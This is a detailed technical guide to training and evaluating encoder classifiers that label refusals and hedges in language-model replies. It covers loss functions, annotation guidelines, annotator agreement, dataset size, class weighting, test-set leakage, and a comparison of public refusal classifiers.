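Here L is the loss for one sentence, y is 1 if the human label is "refusal" and 0 if it is not, p is the classifier's output, and ln is the natural logarithm. Early in training, the classifier might give "I cannot overstate how useful this is" a p of 0.80, since most training sentences with "I cannot" are refusals. The correct label is y = 0, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.80), or about 1.61. Once training has lowered p to 0.07, the loss is also about 0.07.

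The slope of the loss with respect to the score z is p − y, here 0.80. This is positive, so lowering z lowers the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes how each parameter affects z, and an optimiser then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. These include the embeddings and attention matrices as well as the head. A sentence with p = 0.07 and y = 0 has a slope of only 0.07, so sentences whose p is already close to y change the parameters little.

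Training repeats this step on small batches of sentences, and one pass through all the training data is called an epoch. The settings vary little between projects. ProtectAI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* describes a refusal classifier based on DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa with 82 million parameters. Nous Research's *Minos v1* is a refusal classifier based on ModernBERT-large, a newer encoder. Both classifiers use a learning rate (the size of each step) within the range that Liu and colleagues tried.

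| Setting | Liu and colleagues | ProtectAI | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa | ModernBERT-large |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | 16 or 32 | 16 | 24 per processor, accumulated over 8 batches |
| Epochs | up to 10 | 3 | 3 |

The learning rate is low because large steps would overwrite the results of pre-training. Liu and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 6% of steps and then reduced it linearly to zero. They also stopped training early, based on the score on held-out data.

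In ProtectAI's training log, for example, training loss fell in every epoch, from 0.053 to 0.022 to 0.012. Validation loss fell from 0.036 to 0.031, then rose to 0.035, a common sign that a model has begun to memorise its examples. But validation F1 rose in the last epoch, from 0.967 to 0.975. F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each sentence falls, while the loss also penalises a wrong label more heavily when p is extreme. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore give a different classifier from stopping at the highest F1.

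Results also vary from run to run because the head's starting values and the order of the training sentences are random. Liu and colleagues ran each task five times and reported the median.

### When a sentence has several labels

A sentence can be both a hedge and a refusal, as in "I don't think I can help with that". A classifier that applies softmax across the labels can't represent this properly, because its outputs must add up to 1 and a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. The usual solution is a multi-label head, which computes a separate score for each label and passes it through its own sigmoid, so both labels can have a high probability.

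| Label | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hedge | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Disclaimer | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the sigmoids give both correct labels and the softmax loses the hedge. The training loss is the same binary cross-entropy as before, added up over the labels:

L = −Σⱼ [yⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

In this formula, j runs over the labels, yⱼ is 1 if label j applies, and pⱼ is the sigmoid output for that label. Each label can have its own threshold, which is useful when one label is much rarer than another. The encoder processes the sentence only once, so extra labels add almost no computing time. However, human coders must check every training sentence for every label, because an unchecked label would count as a "no" in the loss.

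Kinds of refusal also overlap. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into 16 categories and found that no intuitive scheme could keep them apart. For example, a text-only model asked for an explicit picture may decline both because the content is inappropriate and because it can't draw. They therefore trained a BERT-type classifier with the multi-label loss, but for prediction they applied softmax and took the category with the highest value. The classifier thus returns one category per reply even where the annotators gave two, which probably lowers its measured recall on mixed refusals.

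Some developers merge the labels instead. *Refusal Classifier*, by natong19, presents a model with one yes-or-no output that covers refusals, moralising, disclaimers and unsolicited advice. In one of the developer's own examples, the user asks for a story and the reply begins "Sure!" before noting that what follows is fictional. The classifier labels this a refusal with a probability of 1.0000. This suits someone who wants to remove all such replies from a training set. But a researcher who used the output to calculate a refusal rate would also count disclaimers, and could not separate them afterwards.

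### Sentence, neighbours or prompt

Some sentences have no correct label on their own. "I can't do that" is a refusal if the user asked for a letter in a landlord's name, but an answer if the user asked "Can you remember what I told you last week?" Training on single sentences cannot solve this, because the same tokens need different labels in different conversations. Von Recum and colleagues account for this by defining refusal as a function of the system prompt, the user's messages and the reply.

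The developer has to choose how much of this the encoder receives. A single sentence takes the least compute to process and is often enough to identify a hedge, since the words that weaken a claim ("I suspect", "probably") are usually in the same sentence as the claim.

Including the sentences before and after in the input helps when a word has several senses. "Tenants may keep the keys until Friday" gives permission if the previous sentence quotes a lease, but it is a hedge if the previous sentence speculates about what tenants will do. The developer must then mark which sentence to label, or a hedge in a neighbouring sentence will trigger the label. BERT-type encoders can take two segments with a separator between them, one for the target sentence and one for its context. The human coders need to see the same context that the encoder receives. If they labelled sentences within the whole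 conversation and the encoder gets each sentence alone, some training labels will depend on text missing from its input.

The prompt and the full reply together contain nearly everything needed to judge a refusal, but they take up more room. RoBERTa's limit is 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and a long prompt can use most of it. If the program joins the prompt and reply and then cuts text from the end, it removes part of the reply, which is what the classifier is supposed to label. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem in a reading test. They shortened each question and answer to 128 tokens and then trimmed the passage to fit. A developer could cap the prompt in the same way. The classifier may also learn a shortcut from the prompt, such as treating any reply to a harmful request as a refusal.

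The best-known public refusal classifiers take replies, with or without the prompt, rather than single sentences. Minos takes a prompt and reply, or a conversation of several turns, up to 8,192 tokens. The classifier by natong19 has the same limit but expects one prompt and one reply. ProtectAI's classifier takes only the reply, and its recommended code drops everything after the first 512 tokens, so it would miss a refusal near the end of a long answer. All three will label a single sentence, but that isn't the input their developers intended. Minos and natong19's classifier also need the user's and assistant's turns marked exactly as they were in training.

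The two-segment format can also be used to identify which answer a chatbot chose in a multiple-choice questionnaire. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) used a RoBERTa classifier that pairs the reply with each answer option in turn and picks the option with the highest p. One version adds a "none" option for replies that refuse or choose two answers at once. A similar design could pair a sentence with a written definition of each label, though Stroligo and colleagues did not try that.

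### From sentence labels to a reply label

When a single flagged sentence flags the whole reply, longer replies are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary reply is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false-alarm rate per sentence and n is the number of sentences.

| Sentences in the reply | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
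| 30 | 26.0% | 3.0% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 5.8% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% per sentence leads to wrong flags in about a quarter of ordinary 30-sentence replies. Keeping that share below 5% would require a rate of about 0.17%. The table also shows that differences in reply length can distort comparisons between models. At the 1% rate, if neither model ever hedges but one writes 10 sentences per reply and the other 60, the second will appear to hedge in nearly five times as many replies.

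Errors within a reply are not independent, because a model often repeats a phrase and a classifier that mislabels it once will probably do so again. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer replies. With f at 1% and 30 sentences per reply, the share of wrongly flagged replies could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same replies, to 30%, if no reply has more than one. Estimating the actual share requires checking whole replies.

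Misses, by contrast, become less likely when a reply contains more hedges. If recall is 80% and errors are independent, the classifier catches a reply with one hedge 80% of the time and a reply with three hedges 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Combining sentence labels therefore makes the classifier look better at finding hedged replies but worse at recognizing replies without hedges.

A stricter rule that requires two flagged sentences would bring the 26% down to about 3.6%, but it would miss every one-sentence refusal, and short refusals are common. Neither rule helps with refusals that no single sentence states, or with replies that refuse first and then comply. An encoder that takes the whole reply as input at least has the relevant text in those cases.

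### Newer encoders and longer inputs

A reply of 30 sentences with 20 tokens each has 600 tokens, which exceeds RoBERTa's limit of 512. ModernBERT, released in 2024, accepts 8,192. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so an input 16 times as long needs 256 times as many attention weights. ModernBERT avoids most of this computation by comparing all tokens only in every third layer, according to *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*. The other layers compare each token only with those nearby. The base version has 149 million parameters, according to *DACTYL* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, which makes it slightly larger than RoBERTa-base.

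*mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than 1,800 languages, with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training text. It reports that its model clearly outperforms the previous generation of multilingual encoders on classification. The model is the encoder in natong19's classifier and an obvious candidate for replies in languages other than English, which RoBERTa's pre-training text didn't cover.

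For English sentences, the case for replacing RoBERTa is weaker. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) cite average scores on GLUE, a set of English language tests, of 84.7 for BERT-base, 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3-base. DeBERTaV3 has a different pre-training task, in which a small model replaces some words with plausible alternatives and the encoder must classify each token as original or replaced. Shtopko and colleagues argue that this makes such encoders good classifiers because the alternatives are often near-synonyms, which the encoder must learn to tell apart in context. Their own 31-million-parameter model of this type scored 86.0, nearly level with RoBERTa-base at a quarter of the size.

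Published scores often mix the effects of an encoder's design and its pre-training text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, separated these effects by comparing three French encoders pre-trained on the same data. They fine-tuned each encoder five times per task and averaged the accuracy.

| Task | RoBERTa design | ModernBERT design | DeBERTaV3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
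| Classifying Amazon reviews | 95.07% | 95.18% | 95.63% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 92.00% | 92.79% | 93.06% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.75% | 83.28% | 84.82% |

The DeBERTaV3 design came first on all three tasks, although its pre-training covered the data once and ModernBERT's covered it about three times. On the reviews, the task most like labelling a sentence, the gap between RoBERTa and ModernBERT was smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps were wider where the model had to relate two texts, and those gaps may matter more for judging a reply against its prompt. None of the tasks involved hedges or refusals, so the ranking could differ for them.

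ModernBERT's main advantage in that comparison was speed. Its pre-training took about 1,300 hours of processor time, compared with 2,100 for the RoBERTa design and 2,700 for DeBERTaV3. Part of the gap comes from software optimisations that the DeBERTa models lacked. ModernBERT was also more sensitive to the learning rate, and some of its fine-tuning runs on a question-answering task failed altogether, so a team that switches from RoBERTa should try several learning rates before drawing conclusions.

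An encoder's size can matter more than its generation. Stroligo and colleagues tested four encoders on their questionnaire task. On the two harder sets of questions, RoBERTa-base labeled 83% and 65% of the replies correctly, compared with 60% and 59% for the smaller DistilRoBERTa. On the easiest set, DistilRoBERTa did better, with 96% compared with 90%.

A longer window doesn't help a classifier that takes 20-token sentences. When Antoun and colleagues extended their ModernBERT from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, its accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.18% to 94.86%. A longer window does help with whole replies and conversations, which no longer need to be cut. But the start marker's vector then has to summarise thousands of tokens, and one hedge among them can have little effect on it. Stroligo and colleagues found that all their classifiers did worse on wordier replies, including ones well within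 the limit. A developer who wants to label long replies should therefore include some in the training data.

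## What labelled data the classifier needs

A fine-tuned encoder learns whatever rule its training labels follow, including any inconsistencies, so the team needs a written definition that settles borderline cases before labelling starts.

### Writing the definition

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, had to sort more than 9,000 model replies into "comply", "refuse" and "ambiguous". They wrote a criteria document for an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, and calibrated the judge on 100 pilot replies. The same rules would work for human annotators. Six of them cover cases that keyword matching often gets wrong:

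| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| Soft deflection: cautious remarks such as "it's important to note that..." with no substantive content | Refuse |
| A disclaimer, then the content the user asked for | Comply |
| Sanitised answer: on the topic of a harmful request, but without the usable specifics | Refuse |
| A fictional or hypothetical framing that still contains the harmful specifics | Comply |
| A persona the user asked for | Comply if the model uses it to produce the requested content, refuse if the content is mild |
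| A clarifying question in reply to a harmless but incomplete prompt | Ambiguous |

The first five rulings depend on what the user received, not how the model worded it. A clarifying question neither fulfils the request nor declines it, so Lee and Kondor gave it a separate label. A team training a yes-or-no classifier must either label such replies as refusals or non-refusals, or leave them out of the training data. If it leaves them out, the classifier will still have to label them later without having been trained on any.

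Other researchers define the labels differently. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock and the model replies only, "It's important to remember that locks protect people's property." Lee and Kondor would label this a refusal, but von Recum and colleagues would treat it as a malfunction of the model because the reply neither answers nor openly declines.

Annotation schemes also disagree on how to label the sentence "I can provide a general overview". The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists it as a compliant opening because the model offers help. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies requests for help in getting around rules, has annotators judge whether the user could do what they asked about after reading the reply. If only an overview follows, the user couldn't, so annotators label the reply "deflects".

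Each of these guidelines suits its own study. But if a developer pools training data from several studies, near-identical replies will have opposite labels, and the classifier cannot learn either rule well.

Guidelines for hedging should include worked examples of sentences that annotators could reasonably label either way. "You might want to restart the router" is a polite suggestion, "The repair takes about 30 days" gives an approximate number, and "The study suggests a link" reports someone else's caution. The guidelines should also state whether annotators are labelling the sentence or the whole reply. Under Lee and Kondor's rules, a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then delivers the content counts as compliance, but a sentence classifier for disclaimers should still flag the opening.

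### Measuring agreement between annotators

Two or more people should label the same items independently, because their disagreements show where the definition is unclear. Li and colleagues ran three pilot rounds on 20 to 25 prompt-and-reply pairs. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised their codebook. Two of them then coded 100 pairs. They agreed perfectly on whether and why the model had refused (kappa 1.0), and almost perfectly on features such as apologies (average kappa 0.953). Annotators who had not helped write the codebook would probably agree less.

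Annotators usually agree well on whether a reply is a refusal. The annotators in *Defensive Refusal Bias* reached 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, each pair of the three annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies. Disputed replies typically asked for clarification, stated a limitation before giving partial help, or answered by correcting a false premise in the question. A guideline can specify in advance how to label all of these.

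Agreement is lower when annotators must also say why the model refused. *Cannot or Should Not?*, by von Recum and colleagues, divides refusals into 16 categories under two main branches. "Should not" refusals cover illegal requests, dangerous information, intellectual property, privacy, explicit or offensive content, and answers that the developer's instructions forbid. "Cannot" refusals cover missing skills, formats the model can't produce, invalid premises and several kinds of missing information.

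The researchers collected refusals from public datasets of chatbot conversations and training examples. They started from a few known refusals, searched for replies with similar embeddings, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the process. GPT-4o then suggested categories for each reply, and one of eight annotators corrected them. This produced 8,650 labelled pairs. For a subset of 501, four annotators chose categories without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or each other's answers.

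On that subset, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 between each annotator and the majority. All four annotators chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and for 10.2% they chose four or more different categories between them. Many replies gave no reason for refusing, so annotators had to guess it from the prompt. Some categories were also hard to tell apart. To separate "knowledge cutoff" from "training data limits", an annotator has to know whether a fact could have been in the model's training text.

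These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary refusals, because the researchers chose the 501 replies for variety and included many unusual ones. For the larger set, annotators were asked to correct suggested labels, and people doing this tend to leave the suggestion unchanged. Of the refusals in that set, 72.4% have only one category, and the researchers suspect that a payment or reward scheme based on completed items discouraged annotators from adding a second.

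### Turning votes into a training label

When annotators disagree, the developer needs a rule that turns their votes into a label. Von Recum and colleagues define one as follows:

d = 1 if (number of "refusal" votes) / (number of annotators) ≥ τ, and d = 0 otherwise

Here d is the final label, with 1 for a refusal, and τ (tau) is the minimum share of annotators who must call the reply a refusal for d to be 1. The table applies two values of τ to 100 invented replies, each labelled by four annotators.

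| Votes for "refusal" | Share | Replies | Label at τ = 0.5 | Label at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 8 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 | Refusal | No refusal |
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 | No refusal | No refusal |
| 0 | 0.00 | 70 | No refusal | No refusal |

The "true" refusal rate is 20% at τ = 0.5, 14% at τ = 0.75, 8% if the label requires a unanimous vote, and 30% if one vote is enough. A classifier trained on labels from one threshold will therefore seem to over-count or under-count refusals when tested against labels from another, even if it has learned its own labels perfectly. A threshold of 0.5 also turns every tie into a refusal, so it is better to use an odd number of annotators, which avoids ties.

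Von Recum and colleagues apply the same rule to each category separately, so a refusal can have two categories if enough annotators choose both.

Thresholding loses information, since a 2–2 split and a unanimous vote can produce the same label. A developer can instead train on the share of votes, y. The cross-entropy loss works with any y between 0 and 1 and is lowest when the classifier's output, p, equals y, so a reply with y = 0.5 pulls p towards 0.5. Alternatively, the annotators can discuss each dispute and agree on a label, as Li and colleagues did. That takes longer, but it also corrects plain mistakes.

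### How many examples are enough

A learning curve shows how much labelled data the classifier needs for a particular task. The developer trains the classifier on larger and larger samples, tests each version on the same held-out data, and looks for the point where the score stops rising.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, plotted the performance of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base against the number of labels on eight datasets, with 100 runs per experiment. They looked for the number of labels at which the best fine-tuned encoder overtook the best large language model given only written instructions.

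| Task | Labels needed on average | Labels needed after allowing for variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (2 classes) | 350 | 900 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (2 classes) | 350 | 700 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (2 classes) | 350 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (2 classes) | 4,250 | 6,000 |
| Four topic and intent tasks (4 to 14 classes) | 30–40 | 40–60 |

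The last column uses a stricter test, in which the encoder's mean score minus one standard deviation must beat the language model's mean plus one standard deviation. Sentiment and grammar are the tasks closest to hedge detection because both involve a yes-or-no decision about a single sentence. Their results suggest starting with several hundred to a thousand labels. But the competing language models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current LLM judge would be harder to beat. When the language models received examples in the prompt, the sentiment figure rose from 350 to 9,000.

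Overtaking a language model is also not the same as reaching the best possible score. Studies that looked for the plateau found it at different sizes:

- A BERT model for assigning diagnosis codes to medical records levelled off at about 500 examples, in *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models* (2025).
- *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) found almost no difference between training on up to 1,000 labelled sentences per legal concept and training on all of them.
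- In *SynthEHR-eviction* (2026), which classifies mentions of eviction in health records, BERT models and larger language models gained a lot up to 3,000 examples and typically levelled off after 5,000.

Performance can also plateau because the training data is easy or repetitive. In *SeaAlert* (2026), RoBERTa stopped improving with about half of the training data, but the texts were synthetic distress calls. *SeaAlert* states that real calls may need a larger and more varied dataset.

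An encoder can perform poorly when it is fine-tuned on too little data. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on data from the online retailer Flipkart and measured macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for each class. RoBERTa scored 81.7 with all the training examples and 31.8 with a tenth of them. ModernBERT-base fell further, from 80.0 to 23.2. Wrong labels also reduce performance. Replacing 20% of the training labels lowered RoBERTa's score to 61.0, so checking doubtful labels can be a better use of annotators' time than labelling new examples.

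Labelling time is predictable. *The Insight-Inference Loop* cites a case in which one researcher spent 45 hours labelling 8,631 items for two simple yes-or-no tasks, or about 19 seconds per item. At that speed, three annotators who each label 2,000 sentences would need about 32 hours in total.

### What a rare class needs

The total number of labelled examples can be misleading when one class is rare. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) fine-tuned a BERT classifier to detect whether job advertisements mentioned collaboration. Nearly all of them did, so the rare class was those that didn't. The classifier labelled 45 of the 49 test items correctly (92%), but only one of the four in the rare class. Its F1 score was 0.96 on the common class and 0.33 on the rare one.

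That test set was also too small to measure the rare class, because one more correct answer would have doubled its recall. *Train After You Measure* (2026), which fine-tuned small generative models to sort one person's email, had the same problem. Its main learning curve stopped improving at about 300 labels. On rare labels such as spam, the models reached an F1 of at least 0.3 in only 7 of 36 cases. The test set contained two spam emails and one offer, so each of those 7 results depends on one or two emails.

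For a rare label, the number of positive examples matters more than the total. *REALM* (2025), a typical project, trained RoBERTa-base on 2,000 hand-labelled news articles and Reddit posts to find descriptions of how people use language models. About 15% of them, or roughly 300, were positive. A few hundred positives is a sensible first target for hedges or refusals too, although none of the learning curves cited here are for hedging or refusal classifiers.

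Finding 300 positives can require labelling many times that number of examples. If 10% of sentences contain a hedge, a random sample of 3,000 should be enough. But *CompOrca* estimated that only 1.28% of replies in one large dataset were noncompliant. At that rate, the sample would need about 23,400 replies, which would take more than 120 hours to label at 19 seconds each.

Many teams search for likely positives with keywords, so their training set contains only positives that use those words. Active learning is meant to help by repeating a cycle in which the classifier selects the unlabelled examples expected to be most informative, people label them, and the classifier is retrained. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) notes that one well-known test of this approach began with a keyword search and then measured recall on the class as a whole. That test could not show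 whether active learning had found the kinds of positive that the search missed. It is safer to label some keyword matches and also a random sample of texts with no match.

### Class balance and class weights

Developers often drop examples of the more common class until the classes are equal in size, which is rarely necessary and can waste data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negatives raised recall on spam emails by 0.093 on average compared with a balanced set. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain fell to 0.015. Encoders may behave differently, but *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that adding only common-class examples can raise F1 on the rare class in a sentiment task. The extra examples cover more subjects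 and contexts, which helps the classifier avoid false alarms.

Class weights are an alternative that keeps all the data. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class:

w_c = N / (K × N_c)

Each example in class c gets a weight of N / (K × N_c), where N is the number of training examples, K is the number of classes, and N_c is the number of examples in class c. For 1,000 sentences with 50 hedges, the weight is 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10 for a hedge and 1,000 / (2 × 950), or about 0.53, for any other sentence. A missed hedge therefore adds 19 times as much to the training loss as an equally confident false alarm. The paper adds that weights can't make up for too few examples, since they only increase the influence of the examples already there.

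Weights also change what the classifier's output means. If a sentence has a true probability π of being a hedge, the output that minimises the weighted loss is:

p = w₁π / (w₁π + w₀(1 − π))

Here w₁ is the weight for hedges and w₀ the weight for other sentences. With the weights above, a sentence with only a 5% chance of being a hedge gets p = 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 will produce many false alarms. Balancing the classes by dropping common examples has the same effect. REALM uses a milder weight of 3.0 for its rare class. If the other class had a weight of 1, the output would reach 0.5 at a true probability of 25%. To report a rate, one should either train on the natural mix of classes or choose the threshold on held-out data with that mix.

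### What the public training sets contain

The developers of the three best-known public refusal classifiers made very different choices.

| Classifier | Training examples | Share of refusals | Input | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minos | 387,134 | Not stated | Prompt and reply | Not stated |
| natong19's classifier | 112,102 | 50% | Prompt and reply | Vote of existing classifiers, and an LLM judge |
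| ProtectAI's classifier | About 56,600 | About 10% | Reply only | Existing datasets of refusals and normal replies |

The first row comes from *Minos Refusal Classifier*, Nous Research's model card for Minos. ProtectAI doesn't give the total number of training texts, but its training log shows 3,536 steps per epoch and 16 texts per step, or about 56,600 texts if training ran on a single processor. About 5,700 of those would be refusals, roughly a tenth of the 56,051 refusals in natong19's set.

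The learning curves suggest that a yes-or-no label needs far fewer examples than any of the three sets contains. The extra examples may help with unusual wording, but they can't resolve the sets' different definitions of refusal. Nous Research defines a refusal as declining the request, typically for reasons of safety, ethics or capability. ProtectAI looks for refusals of prompts that fail content moderation. natong19 also counts disclaimers, moralising and unsolicited advice, and comments that developers "may simply have different ideas of what constitutes a refusal". On natong19's test set, ProtectAI's classifier finds only 23% of the responses labelled as refusals, and the difference in definitions probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

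A researcher choosing one of these classifiers should therefore read its definition before looking at the number of examples. None of the three sets has separate labels for hedges, so a hedge classifier needs new labels.

### Hard negatives and unusual positives

A classifier can learn a shortcut if its training data allows one. Suppose 500 training sentences contain "I can't" and 498 of them are refusals. A classifier that treats "I can't" as a refusal gets only two of them wrong, so training does little to make it use the rest of the sentence, and the encoder ends up working like a keyword rule.

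The remedy is to include plenty of hard negatives, which contain a typical keyword but don't belong to the class, and positives that belong to the class but contain no keyword. These invented sentences show both kinds:

| | Keyword, but not in the class | In the class, but no keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't believe how quickly you learned this." | "Let's talk about something else instead." |
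| Hedge | "You may park here after six." | "I wouldn't bet on it." |

Running a keyword rule over unlabelled text is an easy way to find hard negatives, because its false alarms are sentences that contain a keyword but don't hedge or refuse. Positives without keywords take more reading to find. Quan and colleagues checked replies by hand and found that more than a quarter of those without a listed phrase were refusals, so a random sample of unmatched replies would have included many. Where refusals are rarer, finding them this way takes much longer.

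Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to create unusual examples of refusal. The model rewrote each synthetic refusal in five ways, including a "soft refusal" that declines gently without an outright no. These examples are useful additions, but they may not resemble the refusals that models produce in actual use.

### Variety of topics and models

A classifier can also learn to use topic as a shortcut. The Minos model card shows ten sample predictions. The five refusals respond to requests about bombs, phishing, violence and similar subjects, while the five non-refusals respond to harmless requests, such as one for the capital of France. These are only illustrations, and the full training set may be more mixed. But a classifier trained on data that followed this pattern could score well by detecting harmful subjects and ignoring whether the model had declined.

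Each topic in the training data should have examples of both classes, so that the classifier doesn't rely on topic to predict the class. For refusal, the data should include harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Replies to the safe prompts in *XSTest* that look dangerous are a natural source of refusals to harmless requests. For hedging, the data should include confident medical answers as well as cautious ones, or the classifier may learn that medical vocabulary signals a hedge.

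Covering more topics in the training data doesn't always help. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) fine-tuned a generative language model to extract customers' needs from their writing. With 600 training examples, the model performed equally well whether the examples came from four product categories or all ten. Customers probably express needs in similar ways across products. Hedges may vary more between fields, since a doctor's "consistent with" has little in common with a programmer's "should work".

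The examples should also come from several language models, including recent ones, because refusal styles differ between models and change over time. For example, apologies in refusals have become less common since 2024. According to ProtectAI's model card, its classifier might not perform well on styles or topics missing from the training set.

### Keeping near-copies out of the test set

A test score is only meaningful if the classifier hasn't trained on very similar text. This is hard to guarantee with model outputs, because researchers often collect several replies to each prompt, and those replies can be nearly identical.

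Lee and Kondor's main set has 16 replies to each of 461 prompts, eight from each of two models. If a random 20% of these replies were used for testing and the rest for training, almost every test reply would have other replies to the same prompt in the training set. The classifier could then score well by memorising how models answered each prompt. For a given test reply, the chance that all 15 other replies to the same prompt were also in the test set would be about 0.2¹⁵, which is practically zero. Even with five replies per prompt, it would be only about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

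The solution is to assign whole groups to one side or the other:

- Sentences from the same reply stay together, because they share a subject and often repeat phrases.
- Replies to the same prompt stay together, as do replies to reworded versions of it.
- To estimate accuracy on a new topic or a new model, the developer keeps every example from one topic or model out of training.

A preliminary study for *Train After You Measure* used 722 labelled emails and kept each thread on one side of every train-test split, so a reply in the test data never had its original message in the training data.

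Synthetic variations make the problem worse. Von Recum and colleagues expanded 104,000 synthetic examples to about 7.17 million by combining 14 variations of the prompt with 5 of the reply. They left out one combination that made no sense, so each example had 69 versions. A random split of such a set would put versions of nearly every test example into the training data. The researchers avoided this by testing on human-labelled refusals from real datasets.

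Removing duplicates before splitting the data helps, but it doesn't make the test set independent of the training set. natong19 deduplicated the data carefully but acknowledges that the two sets still have similar distributions. The developer's arguments against overfitting, such as the single epoch of training and the similar training and validation losses, show that the classifier didn't simply memorise its examples, but not how well it would do on text from other sources.

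### Labels made by language models

An LLM judge can label thousands of examples for very little money, and an encoder trained on those labels is cheap to run on millions more. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), the researchers paid less than $0.70 to compare three models and label 11,451 tweets with the one they chose.

They also used four encoders to measure how much accuracy was lost in exchange for those savings. With 1,497 training labels from each source, human labels gave a mean F1 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than the language model's. The gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points when the encoders had all 11,451 machine labels, more than seven times as many.

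The gap can be far wider on hard tasks. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa-base on four datasets, first with human labels and then with labels from two small language models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The table gives the macro F1 for each version, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Human labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
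|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Type of product | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

Machine labels barely reduced accuracy on film reviews, where the classes are balanced and the task is easy. The losses were large for manifestos and tweets, which have rare classes and need finer judgement, and the errors were concentrated in the rare classes. Detecting hedges and refusals is usually more like these harder tasks than like classifying film reviews.

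The classifiers were also less consistent when trained on labels from the 7B model. The five training runs produced the same label for only 30% of the manifesto texts, compared with 82% with human labels.

Lu and Smith explain the losses by splitting the expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P stands for the correct label probabilities for each text, P_S for those of the language model that made the labels, and P̂ for those the encoder has learned. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E averages over possible training sets. More machine-labelled data shrinks the second term, because the encoder imitates the language model more closely, but leaves the first term unchanged, so accuracy levels off below what human labels would allow.

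*The Alignment Veto* illustrates the errors an encoder could inherit from a weak judge's refusal labels. People checked 500 of these labels and found that 136 (27.2%) were on replies that gave a substantive answer. An encoder trained on them would learn to classify some real answers as refusals. The judge also occasionally missed refusals in which the model hedged and then offered a non-committal guess, so the encoder could learn to miss those too.

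Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, and Lu and Smith accept that their concern may fade as models improve. Their labelling models were small even by 2025 standards. But a better model still has to follow somebody's definition. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, but that figure excludes replies on which the annotators disagreed. The paper's examples of disputed replies include a clarifying question and a corrected premise, both of which WildGuard labelled as refusals. An encoder trained on WildGuard's labels would probably label such replies as refusals too, even if its developer's guideline defined refusal differently.

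Labelling by a vote of several classifiers, as in natong19's training set, reduces errors that are independent. If three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same indirect refusals, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Voting also makes test results harder to interpret. natong19's classifier agrees with 99.1% of the labels in its own test set, but if the same vote produced those labels, the figure measures agreement with the vote and not with people. The card cites Minos's strong performance on the same test set as reassurance, but it doesn't name the classifiers that voted, and the reassurance would be partly circular if Minos was one of them.

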